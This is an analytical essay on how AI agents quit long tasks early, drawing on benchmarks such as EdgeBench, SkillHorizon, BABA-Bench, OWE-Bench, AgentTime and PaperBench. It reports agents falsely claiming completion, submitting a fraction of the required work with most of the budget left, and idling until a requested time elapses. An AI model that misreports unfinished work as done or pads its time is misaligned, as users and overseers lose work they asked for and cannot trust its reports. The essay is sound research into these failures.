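*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) records how scores rise as agents keep working, which is needed to judge whether an agent that stopped should have continued. It covers 134 tasks, including scientific problems, software engineering, formal mathematics and games. Five models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made three 12-hour attempts at each task. The agents could run their own tests and submit work to a separate judge, which graded it against hidden criteria and returned feedback. The harness also scored their work at regular intervals without showing them the results.

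On any one task, progress was uneven, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some steps backwards. Averaged over all the tasks, however, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The curve accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score over 12 hours. It fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks almost as well. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours alone, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point.

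Other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the exact formula matters less than the general shape. A curve on which every doubling of time adds the same number of points fits clearly worse, with an error of 0.72, because each doubling eventually adds fewer points.

EdgeBench's explanation is that a task consists of many connected parts, and finishing one makes its neighbours easier to finish. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. In the simplest version, let *x* be the share of the final score already earned and let u = ln(t/t_mid). Then

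dx/du = βx(1 − x)

Solving the equation gives the curve above. The equation's right-hand side is largest when half the maximum score has been earned. Per hour, the score rises at a rate of βS(1 − S/S_max)/t. After the halfway point, this rate falls faster than 1/t, so each hour adds less than the one before.

As a hypothetical example of what this means for an agent that stops early, suppose the highest possible score is 60, the agent reaches half that score in three hours, and β is 1.

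| Time spent | Score | Gain from one more hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 hours | 34.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 hours | 40.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 hours | 48.0 | 0.8 |
| 24 hours | 53.3 | 0.2 |

With a 12-hour limit, an agent that stops after two hours gets half the score it could have had. One that stops after six hours leaves half its time unused but loses only a sixth of the score. A faster model that gets halfway in 1.5 hours loses about a third of its 12-hour score by stopping after two hours. EdgeBench estimates that the speed at which new models learn during a task has doubled roughly every three months since September 2025, so the score lost by stopping at a given hour may be changing quickly too.

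Extra time may help agents less outside EdgeBench. EdgeBench selected tasks that no current agent could finish and that reward continued work, and its judge gave agents feedback on their performance. MLE-bench agents get no such feedback, and Brilliantov and colleagues found that most of the improvement on its competitions came in the first five to ten hours, followed by occasional jumps. An agent also can't use an average curve to predict whether its current plateau will last another hour or another day.

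Rank and colleagues put the cost of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, and the model calls in Opus 4.5's long run cost $4.62 in total. An agent that stops with seven of its ten hours unused therefore saves roughly $20 in computing. A user who wants the best possible model would probably pay that for even a small chance of a better result.

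## Unfinished work submitted as complete on long administrative and terminal tasks

Unfinished work is easier to measure on administrative and repair tasks than on machine learning tasks, where a model can nearly always be improved a little. If an agent has to publish 81 pages and publishes 11, it has left 70 undone. Four benchmarks from 2026 set long tasks of this kind. They show how much work an agent left, and often whether the agent or the budget ended the run.

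Researchers had previously found premature stops by labelling failed runs by hand. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper from the research organisation METR, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) labelled 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4 abandoned the task prematurely in 8 runs and o1 in 16. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and 2 of o1's. But o1 could solve more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and its higher count of premature stops doesn't show that it would give up sooner on the same task.

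*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang et al., 2025) classifies failures in systems where several agents share a task. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure. One is premature termination, which means ending an exchange or a task before the agents have shared the necessary information or met the objective. Another is failing to recognise that it is time to stop. The premature termination label doesn't measure how much work remained.

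### Who ended the failed runs

BABA-Bench tests agents on helping patients obtain care. In one case, for example, an agent may have to find out which insurer pays for a new walker, get a prescription and order the walker. The agent starts with a brief and a few contacts, and has to discover who else is involved and what they know. Vasudevan and colleagues based 47 such cases on real ones and ran 14 models three times on each. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of the 1,974 runs and missed at least one in the other 1,053.

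Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, simulated seven kinds of business work, including accounting, logistics and document publishing. They ran five models on 1,050 tasks. Each task consists of many similar items, and later items depend on the results of earlier ones. A scripted reference program first completes the task, which proves that it can be done and sets the budget:

allowed tool calls = R + A/2, rounded up

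Here R is the number of calls the reference program made, and A is how many of those carried out business operations rather than looking something up. If the program made 1,200 calls, 900 of them operations, an agent would be allowed 1,650. In successful runs, the typical agent needed 8% to 12% more calls than the reference program, so the allowance usually left some room.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a robot's mapping software, with a 90-minute limit. A hidden grader scored the parts of each task and combined the scores into a number between 0 and 1. A run counted as solved if it reached 0.95.

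| Benchmark | Limit on each run | Failed runs ended by the agent | Failed runs ended by the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BABA-Bench | 150 actions | 744 of 1,053 (71%) | 219 (21%) |
| SkillHorizon | Set from the reference run | 2,558 of 2,826 (91%) | 169 (6%) |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 90 minutes | 124 of 660 (19%) | 518 (78%) |

A few runs fit neither column. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, faults in the harness account for the remaining 3%. The benchmark's breakdown also seems to omit some runs, since 17 models on 46 tasks make 782 runs, and subtracting the 50 solved leaves 732 failures, not 660. Even if all 72 missing runs were early exits, timeouts would still be the large majority.

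The fourth benchmark, *Agent in a Bottle*, has no pass mark, so no run officially fails. The agent must answer the same question about each of between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, such as product listings, with ten hours, one A100 processor and 5 million tokens. It can't read every item. On one of the three tasks, doing so with Claude Opus 5 would cost an estimated $17,273, while that model's actual runs cost about $26 each. The agent therefore has to write a program or train a small model that can answer cheaply. The budget stopped 21 of the 60 runs.

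### How much work was left

In 97% of the BABA-Bench runs that agents ended early, the agent had taken at least one action that changed the case, such as placing an order or sending a form. Vasudevan and colleagues also sorted the 834 incomplete runs that ended short of the limit by what was missing. In 330, the only work left was to find out a fact, obtain a document or confirm a result. In 146, only operations or forms remained, and in 358, both kinds of work remained.

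Agents stopped with much of the work undone far more often on larger tasks. SkillHorizon measures a task's size by the number of tokens in the reference program's tool calls and their results, which ranges from 64,000 to about a million. Liu and colleagues counted the failed final answers where the agent had met less than a quarter of the goals and had more than half of its tool calls left. The table gives these as a share of failed answers for all five models together, and the typical unused tool-call allowance for two of them.

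| Task size (tokens) | Failed answers with under 25% done and over 50% of calls left | Median calls unused, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Median calls unused, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64K | 2.4% | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| 128K | 5.2% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| 256K | 15.3% | 44.7% | 14.5% |
| 512K | 31.4% | 90.8% | 25.9% |
| 1M | 54.0% | 96.1% | 53.9% |

Runs on larger tasks also fail more often, so the share of all runs that ended this way rose even more steeply, from 0.5% to 36.3%. In its failed runs on the largest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash typically met about 1% of the goals before submitting a final answer. It completed 78.6% of the smallest tasks, which required the same kinds of work but less of it.

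GPT-5.6 Sol produced the clearest case. Its task was to review and publish 81 linked pages, with 1,715 tool calls allowed. It stopped after 11 pages, having used 172 calls, or 10% of its allowance. At that rate, the other 70 pages would have taken about 1,100 of the remaining 1,543 calls. Later pages may have needed more calls because they build on earlier ones, but the agent had plenty left to continue.

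Not every model behaved this way. Grok 4.6 completed 52.4% of the largest tasks. In one of them, a logistics job, it arranged all 256 bookings using 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which returned errors.

*Agent in a Bottle* reports the most extreme shortfall. One agent submitted a file of 49 answers and marked the task complete with about 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left, although even the smallest workload in the benchmark has 2.6 million items. The harness replaces each missing answer with an uninformative one, such as an empty string or a random label, so such a file receives almost no credit.

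A low score on that benchmark isn't enough to tell whether an agent quit, however, because an agent that spends its whole budget on a method that doesn't work can score as badly as one that hardly starts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar average scores, 0.050 and 0.061, on a scale where 0 means uninformative answers and 1 means perfect ones. But Flash-Lite's runs cost 22 cents on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cost $11.73.

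### What the agents said about it

BABA-Bench provides the best evidence on false completion, because reviewers read the agents' final summaries without knowing the model or the result. About a third of the clear claims of completion were false. Claude Opus 5 was right 88% of the time when it claimed completion, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 30% of the time. All the agents could consult a general guide, "Close the Loop", which included the instruction never to report a task complete based on a promise.

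SkillHorizon's instructions allow an agent to end a task unfinished if it states accurately what remains and explains why it is stopping, so an agent that stops early has not necessarily made a false claim. The instructions also warn that a final answer is not a progress update. When the agent submits a final answer, the harness prompts it to confirm, and the run ends only if the agent submits again without doing more work. In the 81-page run, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed its decision to stop, so it probably did not end the run by accident or mean only to report progress. Liu and colleagues' figures measure the work left undone, so they are evidence of early quitting whether or not the final answers falsely claimed completion.

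Li and colleagues found 14 "false finishes," their term for early exits at a score of 0.75 or more. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, stopped at 0.92 on a database task. The researchers conclude that agents overestimate how complete their work is and don't check it enough before stopping.

That explanation fits these 14 runs better than the other 110 early exits, which scored lower. Kimi K2.6's early exits averaged only 0.11, so it may have been giving up rather than misjudging a nearly finished job. The definition also depends on the score, not on what the agent believed or claimed. Half of the 14 runs came from one task, on which seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They may all have missed the same requirement. The tests available to the agents covered only file formats, command-line behaviour and a few simple examples, while most of the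 score came from harder hidden cases. An agent that had fixed every visible error would have had little evidence of what was still wrong.

### Did the agents know what to do next?

A verified route in BABA-Bench lists the necessary steps, the evidence each step requires and any waiting periods. Without a route, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached every required outcome in 54 of 141 runs and stopped before the action limit in the other 87. With a route, it succeeded in 137 of 141. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 improved from 74 successful runs to 138.

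In one case, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair, and she also needs help with groceries. Under the brief, the agent must not stop once it has found equipment or started a request. It must make sure the new walker reaches her home, give her safety advice while she waits, and schedule a follow-up. A safe route takes 27 operations over five simulated days. None of the 42 ordinary runs, three by each of the 14 models, reached every required outcome. But with verified routes, Muse Spark completed all 47 cases, including this one, in one of its three rounds.

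The agents could therefore do the work once they had a route, but the experiment doesn't fully separate failures from not knowing the route from failures to judge whether the work was finished. Agents normally can't see the list of required outcomes, so from a route they learn both what to do next and what still has to happen before the case is complete. A route would therefore also help an agent that would otherwise have wrongly believed it was finished. It may also have shortened the work, which would make the experiment a weaker test of persistence.

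Removing the delays, deadlines and irrelevant contacts from the cases did not help, so these obstacles don't seem to be why agents stopped. Lowering the models' reasoning setting reduced how often they reached every outcome, from 38% to 26% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 52% to 44% for Muse Spark. This fits a planning problem, though less reasoning could also make an agent worse at judging its progress.

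Confusion about what to do is a less convincing explanation for the 81-page run, because the agent had the list of pages and written procedures for processing them, and it had already completed 11. A long history had not made it lose track of its instructions either. The harness starts summarising old messages when the conversation reaches about 200,000 tokens, and this run had not reached that length.

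Across SkillHorizon, runs with at least one such summary met 71.3% of their goals, against 37.0% for runs without one. This doesn't show that summarising helps, because an agent that stops early never accumulates enough text to need a summary, so the comparison is partly between agents that kept working and agents that quit.

### The same model in another harness

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the accounting tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It completed 42 of them (84%), compared with 9 (18%) in the main harness. Both configurations used the same reasoning setting and calculated the allowance in the same way, and Codex had no access to the web, a command line or additional agents.

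Codex differed from the main harness in several other ways. In the main harness, the model had to write each reply as a block of structured text, which could request up to 32 tool calls before any results came back. It worked through an interface organised around written procedures and supplied scripts, whereas in Codex it called the business tools directly. Codex also had its own way of condensing old messages, and requests reached the model through a different service. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

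The improvement in Codex is also limited evidence about the 81-page run, even though both results describe GPT-5.6 Sol. The page task came from the document-publishing environment, where the model often left much of the work undone, whereas in the accounting environment it usually met most of the individual goals. On the largest accounting tasks, it met an average of 85.8% of the goals but completed none of the tasks, because a complete task also requires the accounts to balance at each stage and the final release to pass review and be published. Much of the improvement in Codex may therefore have come from completing these last steps correctly. Nobody ran the page task in Codex, so it is unknown whether the model would have continued past page 11 there.

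Still, the size of the change also suggests that results depend on the harness as well as the model. The main harness's confirmation prompt didn't prevent early stops, because the agent could just confirm. Some deployed harnesses go further and prevent a run from ending while listed work remains.

### Why timeouts dominate on one benchmark

Differences between models alone don't explain why most failed runs hit the limit on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench but not on BABA-Bench or SkillHorizon. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on all three. It used all 150 actions in at most 19 of its 56 incomplete BABA-Bench runs, and it ended 746 of its 855 failed SkillHorizon runs with a final answer. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, timeouts were the most common ending for every model's failed runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol's. The reasoning settings differed, but a general tendency to quit would not produce such different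 patterns.

One reason is that the two benchmarks' limits leave different amounts of room. The typical verified route in BABA-Bench takes 16 operations and the longest takes 45, so 150 actions allow a good deal of exploration. Li and colleagues set the difficulty of their terminal tasks by running DeepSeek V4 Pro for 90 minutes at a time and adjusting the tasks until they were hard but still possible. A model that works at a similar speed will often run out of time. The average run lasted 88.9 minutes, and the runs that timed out were mostly far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues therefore consider inefficient use of time the larger problem on their benchmark.

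Tight limits can't be the whole explanation, because SkillHorizon's allowance is also fairly close to what a successful run needs, and agents rarely exhausted it. The type of work may also matter. Many of the terminal tasks begin with a deliberately broken program, so the agent keeps encountering errors that suggest what to do next. SkillHorizon's tasks are long lists of similar items, and after finishing one, the agent has to start the next without an error to prompt it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the terminal runs that ended near completion, where agents stopped after dealing with the visible errors.

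Scoring rules also affect how risky it is to work until the limit. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives partial credit for whatever state the work is in when time runs out. In *Agent in a Bottle*, only the answers already written to the output file count. An agent still training its small model when the budget runs out, with no answers saved, gets the score for uninformative guesses. That risk could justify leaving an hour or a few hundred thousand tokens unused, but not stopping after 49 answers.

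## Experiments that change the time limit or the option to stop

Most of the evidence so far comes from agents working under one fixed time limit. Some researchers have instead changed the limit, or removed the agent's option to stop, while keeping the model and task the same, so any difference in results comes from the change.

### OWE-Bench and how much time its agents use

Cole and colleagues, at the company Mercor, published several such experiments in November 2026 with their benchmark OWE-Bench. It has 26 tasks: eight in software engineering, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. One task is to design an electric aircraft, and another is to train a small language model to solve chess puzzles. The time limits range from 4 to 18 hours, with a median of 8.

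Every task has a baseline *b*, which is the reward for the starting solution, and a ceiling *c*, which is an estimate of the best result that current technology could achieve. A submission with reward *r* scores

score = 100 × (*r* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. If the starting design is worth 0.2 and the ceiling is 1, an agent that reaches 0.6 scores 50. A separate grader calculates *r* after the run on hidden cases. During the run, the agent can test its work only on the example cases that come with the task.

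Fourteen models each made eight attempts at every task, for a total of 2,912 trials. The agent ended the run by making a final submission in 91% of trials and reached the time limit without submitting in 7%. In 59% of trials, it submitted with more than 10% of its time left.

| Model | Share of time limit used | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 44.2 |
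| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 92% | 32.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 29.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 61% | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 11.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 63% | 7.0 |
| Beam 1.0 | 32% | 3.3 |
| Inkling | 8% | 1.1 |

As on PostTrainBench, the time a model used does not predict its score well. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 used almost the same share of their allotted time, but Opus scored 30 points higher. Inkling stopped soonest, but on six of the tasks none of its attempts improved on the starting solution, so it may have stopped because it had no other approaches to try.

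Cole and colleagues accepted only tasks that strong agents found difficult. They rejected a task if an agent's average result reached two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. Agents therefore nearly always had room to improve, so stopping early probably forfeits more improvement on this benchmark than it does in ordinary engineering work.

### The same tasks under shorter limits

Six of the models also attempted every task at seven shorter limits, from 1/128 of the full time to half of it. On an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is 3 minutes and 45 seconds. Only the limit and the time stated in the instructions changed. The table gives the share of the limit that each model used, with its score in brackets. Some shares exceed 100% because the harness checks the time only between turns.

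| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/2 | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% (2.9) | 83% (9.0) | 85% (22.1) | 87% (43.5) | 86% (54.6) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% (8.1) | 101% (14.7) | 100% (27.6) | 98% (38.6) | 95% (44.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% (2.3) | 64% (4.9) | 70% (14.4) | 75% (31.6) | 75% (41.6) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% (6.7) | 101% (14.7) | 100% (26.6) | 98% (37.2) | 95% (41.2) |
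| GLM-5.3 | 103% (0.4) | 94% (2.4) | 86% (5.0) | 80% (9.2) | 74% (11.8) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% (1.1) | 89% (3.3) | 74% (6.6) | 60% (9.6) | 56% (12.4) |

The two GPT models keep working until time runs out under almost any limit. The two Claude models stop on their own before the limit, Fable 5.2 after 82% to 88% of the time and Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%. At these average shares, Opus would work on an eight-hour task for six hours under the full limit, but for little more than two minutes under the shortest one. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash work for more hours as the limit grows, but use a smaller share of it.

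Part of the difference between the GPT and Claude models comes from how they handle slow commands. The GPT models more often run them in the background and keep working. At the shorter limits, typical GPT runs spent 93% to 99% of their time in model calls, compared with 32% to 73% for typical Claude runs. At the longer limits, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. This waiting is counted as work in the share of the limit used.

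Every model scored higher with each doubling of the limit. Each doubling added roughly 5 points for the GPT models, while the gain for the Claude models rose from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. Astra therefore leads Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, the two are about level at a quarter, and Fable leads by 10 points at the full limit.

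More time can also change how a single agent's results rank across task types. *AutoDataBench* (2026) has agents write new versions of existing tasks that should have a set difficulty for another model. Kimi K3 did worst on command-line tasks with 45 minutes, but with 180 minutes it improved more on them than on the other two types. An agent has to run the other model on a draft to find out how hard it is, then adjust the draft, which takes time.

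### Changing only the stated limit

A shorter time limit can lower an agent's score by cutting off its work or by leading it to attempt less. To separate these effects, Cole and colleagues compared runs that the limit did not cut off. Opus 5.5 suits this test because it nearly always stops on its own.

The clearest case is the aircraft task. The agent receives a starting design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code, but not the simulator that will grade its aircraft. It can build its own models of the physics and make twelve test flights. In 48 runs, Opus had the standard limit of eight hours. In another 96, the instructions gave it four hours, and everything else stayed the same.

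The eight-hour runs scored 14.3 points higher on average than the four-hour runs (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7). Yet 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs ended within four hours, and the four-hour runs typically stopped after 1.1 hours. No run in either group reached its limit, so the agents behaved differently because of the time limit stated in their instructions, not because the harness cut them off.

This is strong evidence of early quitting. Most runs with the eight-hour limit took no more than four hours, so the agents with the four-hour limit had time to do the same work but stopped anyway. The ten runs that lasted longer than four hours are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Each would have had to beat the four-hour average by about 69 points, which would put it close to the ceiling. Only one of the 112 leaderboard attempts at this task reached the ceiling.

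A test on forecasting storm surges gave a similar result. Opus ran 48 times with the standard four-hour limit and 48 times with an eight-hour limit. The longer limit raised the score by 7.1 points (3.6 to 10.5) and the average working time from 2.3 to 3.4 hours. No run reached its limit, and 40 of the runs with the eight-hour limit ended within four hours.

Raising the limit on the aircraft task again, from eight hours to sixteen, added 10.8 points (2.1 to 19.3). Opus worked for an average of 8.9 hours, up from 2.5. This comparison is slightly weaker because the eight-hour runs took place three days earlier.

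Cole and colleagues read 720 runs of Opus on five tasks to find out why Opus stopped. On four of the tasks, it looked up its deadline in the first or second step, then stopped when it judged that too little time remained for another change and a full check. On the aircraft task, it used all twelve test flights in every run and typically submitted 15 to 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours left. In one run, it wrote that it would struggle to check further changes without more flights. A shorter stated limit made it use the flights faster. The median time to the twelfth flight was 79 minutes under an eight-hour limit and 51 minutes under a four-hour limit.

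Running out of test flights is a reasonable ground for stopping, but it can't fully explain why Opus stopped, because with sixteen hours it typically worked for another 2.6 hours after its last flight. It also spaced its flights about four times as far apart, so the higher score may have come from the work between flights, the work after the last one, or both.

GLM-5.3 worked on this task for about as long with a sixteen-hour limit (1.61 hours) as with an eight-hour limit (1.57 hours), and scored almost the same, in 24 runs at each limit. Under both limits, it flew its twelve flights at the same pace and stopped about 16 minutes after the last. It may still respond to deadlines on other tasks, since it used about a fifth of its eight hours here but 74% of the full limit across the whole benchmark.

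Opus appears to use the stated limit as a guide to how much work to attempt, and it leaves a margin before the deadline. Mistaking an unfinished design for a finished one can't fully explain these stops, because if that were the only cause, the deadline should make little difference. Opus may misjudge time, for example by overestimating how long another change and check would take. It may also reasonably infer that a user who allows sixteen hours wants more thorough work than one who allows four. Or its training may have rewarded finishing comfortably before a deadline. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the run lengths, caps or penalties it used in training, so the experiment can't show which of these is responsible.

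False beliefs do seem to explain some of the model's other stops. One task was to compress a record of database changes into a short script. Opus stopped about an hour early because it believed little was left to gain, although it had not tested its script on larger, unfamiliar workloads.

### When stating a budget makes no difference

Changing a prompt can alter an agent's results even if the content of the change is irrelevant. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a placebo. Their agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, to repair short Python functions. They ran it on 136 tasks, four times per task in each condition, and ended any run that used up its budget of 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts.

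| What the agent was told | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the budget | 53.5% |
| Its token budget | 57.9% |
| A neutral sentence of similar length | 60.7% |

Agents told their budget did 4.4 points better than agents given no added sentence. But they did worse than agents given a neutral placebo sentence, which said only that the task was one of a batch (a difference of −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7). Updating the agent on its remaining tokens at every turn didn't help either.

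In another condition, the prompt stated the same 1,532-token budget but the harness didn't enforce it. The agent used an average of 9,281 tokens, about six times the stated budget and close to the 10,088 it used with no stated budget or cap. This small model evidently didn't plan around the stated budget the way Opus plans around a deadline.

The finding is compatible with the aircraft result, because these were short repairs on which the agent tended to run out of tokens rather than stop early. It also gives a reason to trust the aircraft comparison. Both groups of Opus runs had a stated limit and only the number differed, so adding a sentence that states a limit can't explain the gap.

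### One full run or two shorter runs

If returns fall as a run goes on, an agent might do better to stop halfway and start again. Cole and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks. In one arm, the agent made a single run with the full limit. In the other, it made two independent runs with half the limit each and submitted the one that scored better on the example cases. They repeated each arm 48 times for every combination of model and task.

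The single full run won by 5.7 points on average (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). The table below splits this difference into the loss from halving the time and the gain from choosing between two runs. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Task | Halving the time | Choosing the better run | Two short runs compared with one full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model to handle longer texts | −17.8 | +5.1 | −12.7 |
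| Aircraft design | −14.1 | +6.1 | −8.1 |
| Cheaper concrete buildings | −9.8 | +2.8 | −7.0 |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | −1.3 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Arranging a program's code to load less memory | −5.5 | +5.3 | −0.1 |
| Average | −9.7 | +4.0 | −5.7 |

Two short runs didn't clearly win on any task, though they nearly tied on the last two tasks in the table. Even if the agent had always known which of its two runs would score higher on the hidden cases, two short runs would still have lost by 3.4 points on average. Brilliantov and colleagues similarly found that most models did better in one continued session than in repeated fresh attempts.

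On the building and code-arrangement tasks, half-length runs ended with about the same score that full-length runs had reached at their midpoint. The shorter limit seems to have reduced the amount of work without making it more focused. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive.

### Returns late in a run

The final hours of a full-length run may add little, even where one full run beats two shorter ones. On the building and code-arrangement tasks, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and 2 points in the last.

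To estimate what more time would add, Cole and colleagues took 192 finished submissions on these two tasks and gave each to a new run of the same model for one more hour. The new run received the submitted work but none of the earlier conversation. The extra hour added half a point on average, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 2.0, which includes zero. Adding an instruction to check every change before submitting did not improve the result.

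Results varied across runs, models and tasks. About 54% of the new runs improved the submission and 25% made it worse. Sol gained 2.5 points on buildings and 2.9 on code arrangement. Opus gained 1.8 points on buildings but lost 5.1 on code arrangement.

On average, Opus had left 40 minutes to an hour of its four-hour limit unused on these tasks. An extra hour helped so little that Opus was probably about right to stop when it did, unlike on the aircraft task. But continuing the original session might have helped more than this test suggests, because a new run has to work out what the earlier one had already tried.

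Working longer also gives an agent more chances to replace a good result with a worse one. On the aircraft task, some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one. Their best earlier submission scored an average of 0.047 higher than their final one, on a reward scale with a maximum of 1. Across the tasks the researchers examined, the loss was less than 2 points on the benchmark's 100-point scale. The loss was small partly because agents can usually tell which of their versions is better.

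### Asking an agent to work for a set time

A time limit sets when an agent must stop, but doesn't require it to keep working until then. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including PostTrainBench, with instructions to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent attempted each task three times with different requested durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. The harness didn't enforce the requested duration or make agents resume work if they stopped early.

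The agents differed greatly in how closely they followed the requested time. When the requested time was 16 times longer, GPT-6 Astra worked 12.1 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable. At the longest requested time for each task, Fable stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of that time.

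The type of task explains much of the difference between Fable 5.1's behaviour and that of the Claude models on OWE-Bench, which worked much longer when they had more time. Many AgentTime tasks have a definite answer, and an agent that has found it has little left to do. When the requested working time was 16 times longer, Fable worked about 8.5 times longer on five benchmarks with more open-ended work, and about 1.6 times longer on the rest. On one optimisation problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

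Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks, running Fable in OpenAI's Codex and Astra in Anthropic's Claude Code. Astra still followed the requested times much more closely than Fable did. Most of the difference between the two agents came from the model, but the harness had some effect. Astra was on time in 61% of these runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code.

An agent that uses all the requested time may not spend it all working. The researchers examined 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that required tools. In 11, the agent was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. Developers who judge persistence only by hours used could therefore reward waiting. On OWE-Bench, Astra doesn't seem to fill its time by waiting, since its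 typical runs at the shorter limits spent at least 93% of the time in calls to the model.

Asking for more time also left most scores unchanged. For each agent, nearly two-thirds of tasks had the same score at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and only about a quarter improved. When more time would not raise the score, an agent that stops early disobeys the instruction but may lose nothing by the economic standard. But on one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

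Because the instruction asks for more work, it is close to the bare "continue" prompt that could help separate the three causes. But the agent receives it before the run starts, when it has not yet decided that it is finished, so any of the three causes could still make it stop early. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models learn to control their running time when reinforcement learning emphasises instructions about duration. They didn't test this, and the developers haven't disclosed enough about training for outsiders to check. Sol and Astra come from the same developer and ran in the same harness, so the difference between them must come from the models themselves, perhaps from their training or general ability.

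### Taking away the option to stop

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, went further and prevented some agents from ending a run. In their benchmark, which OpenAI released in April 2025, an agent must reproduce the results of a machine learning paper by writing all the code from scratch. The benchmark divides the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 requirements. A language model grades the work, and the score is the weighted share of requirements met. Each agent had up to 12 hours and one graphics processor.

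In the ordinary harness, a model could end its run at any time. The researchers read several logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either to have completed the replication or to have met a problem it couldn't solve. The highest average score was 21.0%, so the claims of a complete replication were almost certainly false.

The researchers then tested three of the models in a modified harness that removed the option to end the run, so the agent had to continue until its time ran out. The modified harness also changed the prompts to encourage the agent to work one small piece at a time.

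| Model | Able to stop | Unable to stop, with new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The variant nearly doubled o1's score and more than tripled o3-mini's, but lowered Claude's. Claude had rarely finished early, so it had less to gain from losing the option to stop. Starace and colleagues also suspected that the new prompts favoured OpenAI's models, and thought Claude might outperform o1 if the option to stop were removed but the original prompts were kept. Nabi and colleagues' neutral sentence changed results by 7.2 points, so the effect of new prompts needs to be separated from the effect of removing the option to stop.

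Being unable to stop led o1 to write much more code, but not to get more experiments working. Its score on requirements for writing correct code rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, while its score on requirements for running that code successfully went from 5.7% to 4.5%, a change within the margin of error. It reproduced none of the papers' results in either harness.

Most of the 12 hours may have added little to o1's score. In a longer test on four of the papers, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and extending its runs to 36 hours raised its average on the full benchmark only from 24.4% to 26.0%. The variant's large gain must therefore have come mainly from runs that would otherwise have ended very early, or from the new prompts. More progress was possible, since on three of the papers the best attempts by people who had or were pursuing a machine learning PhD averaged 41.4% after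 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

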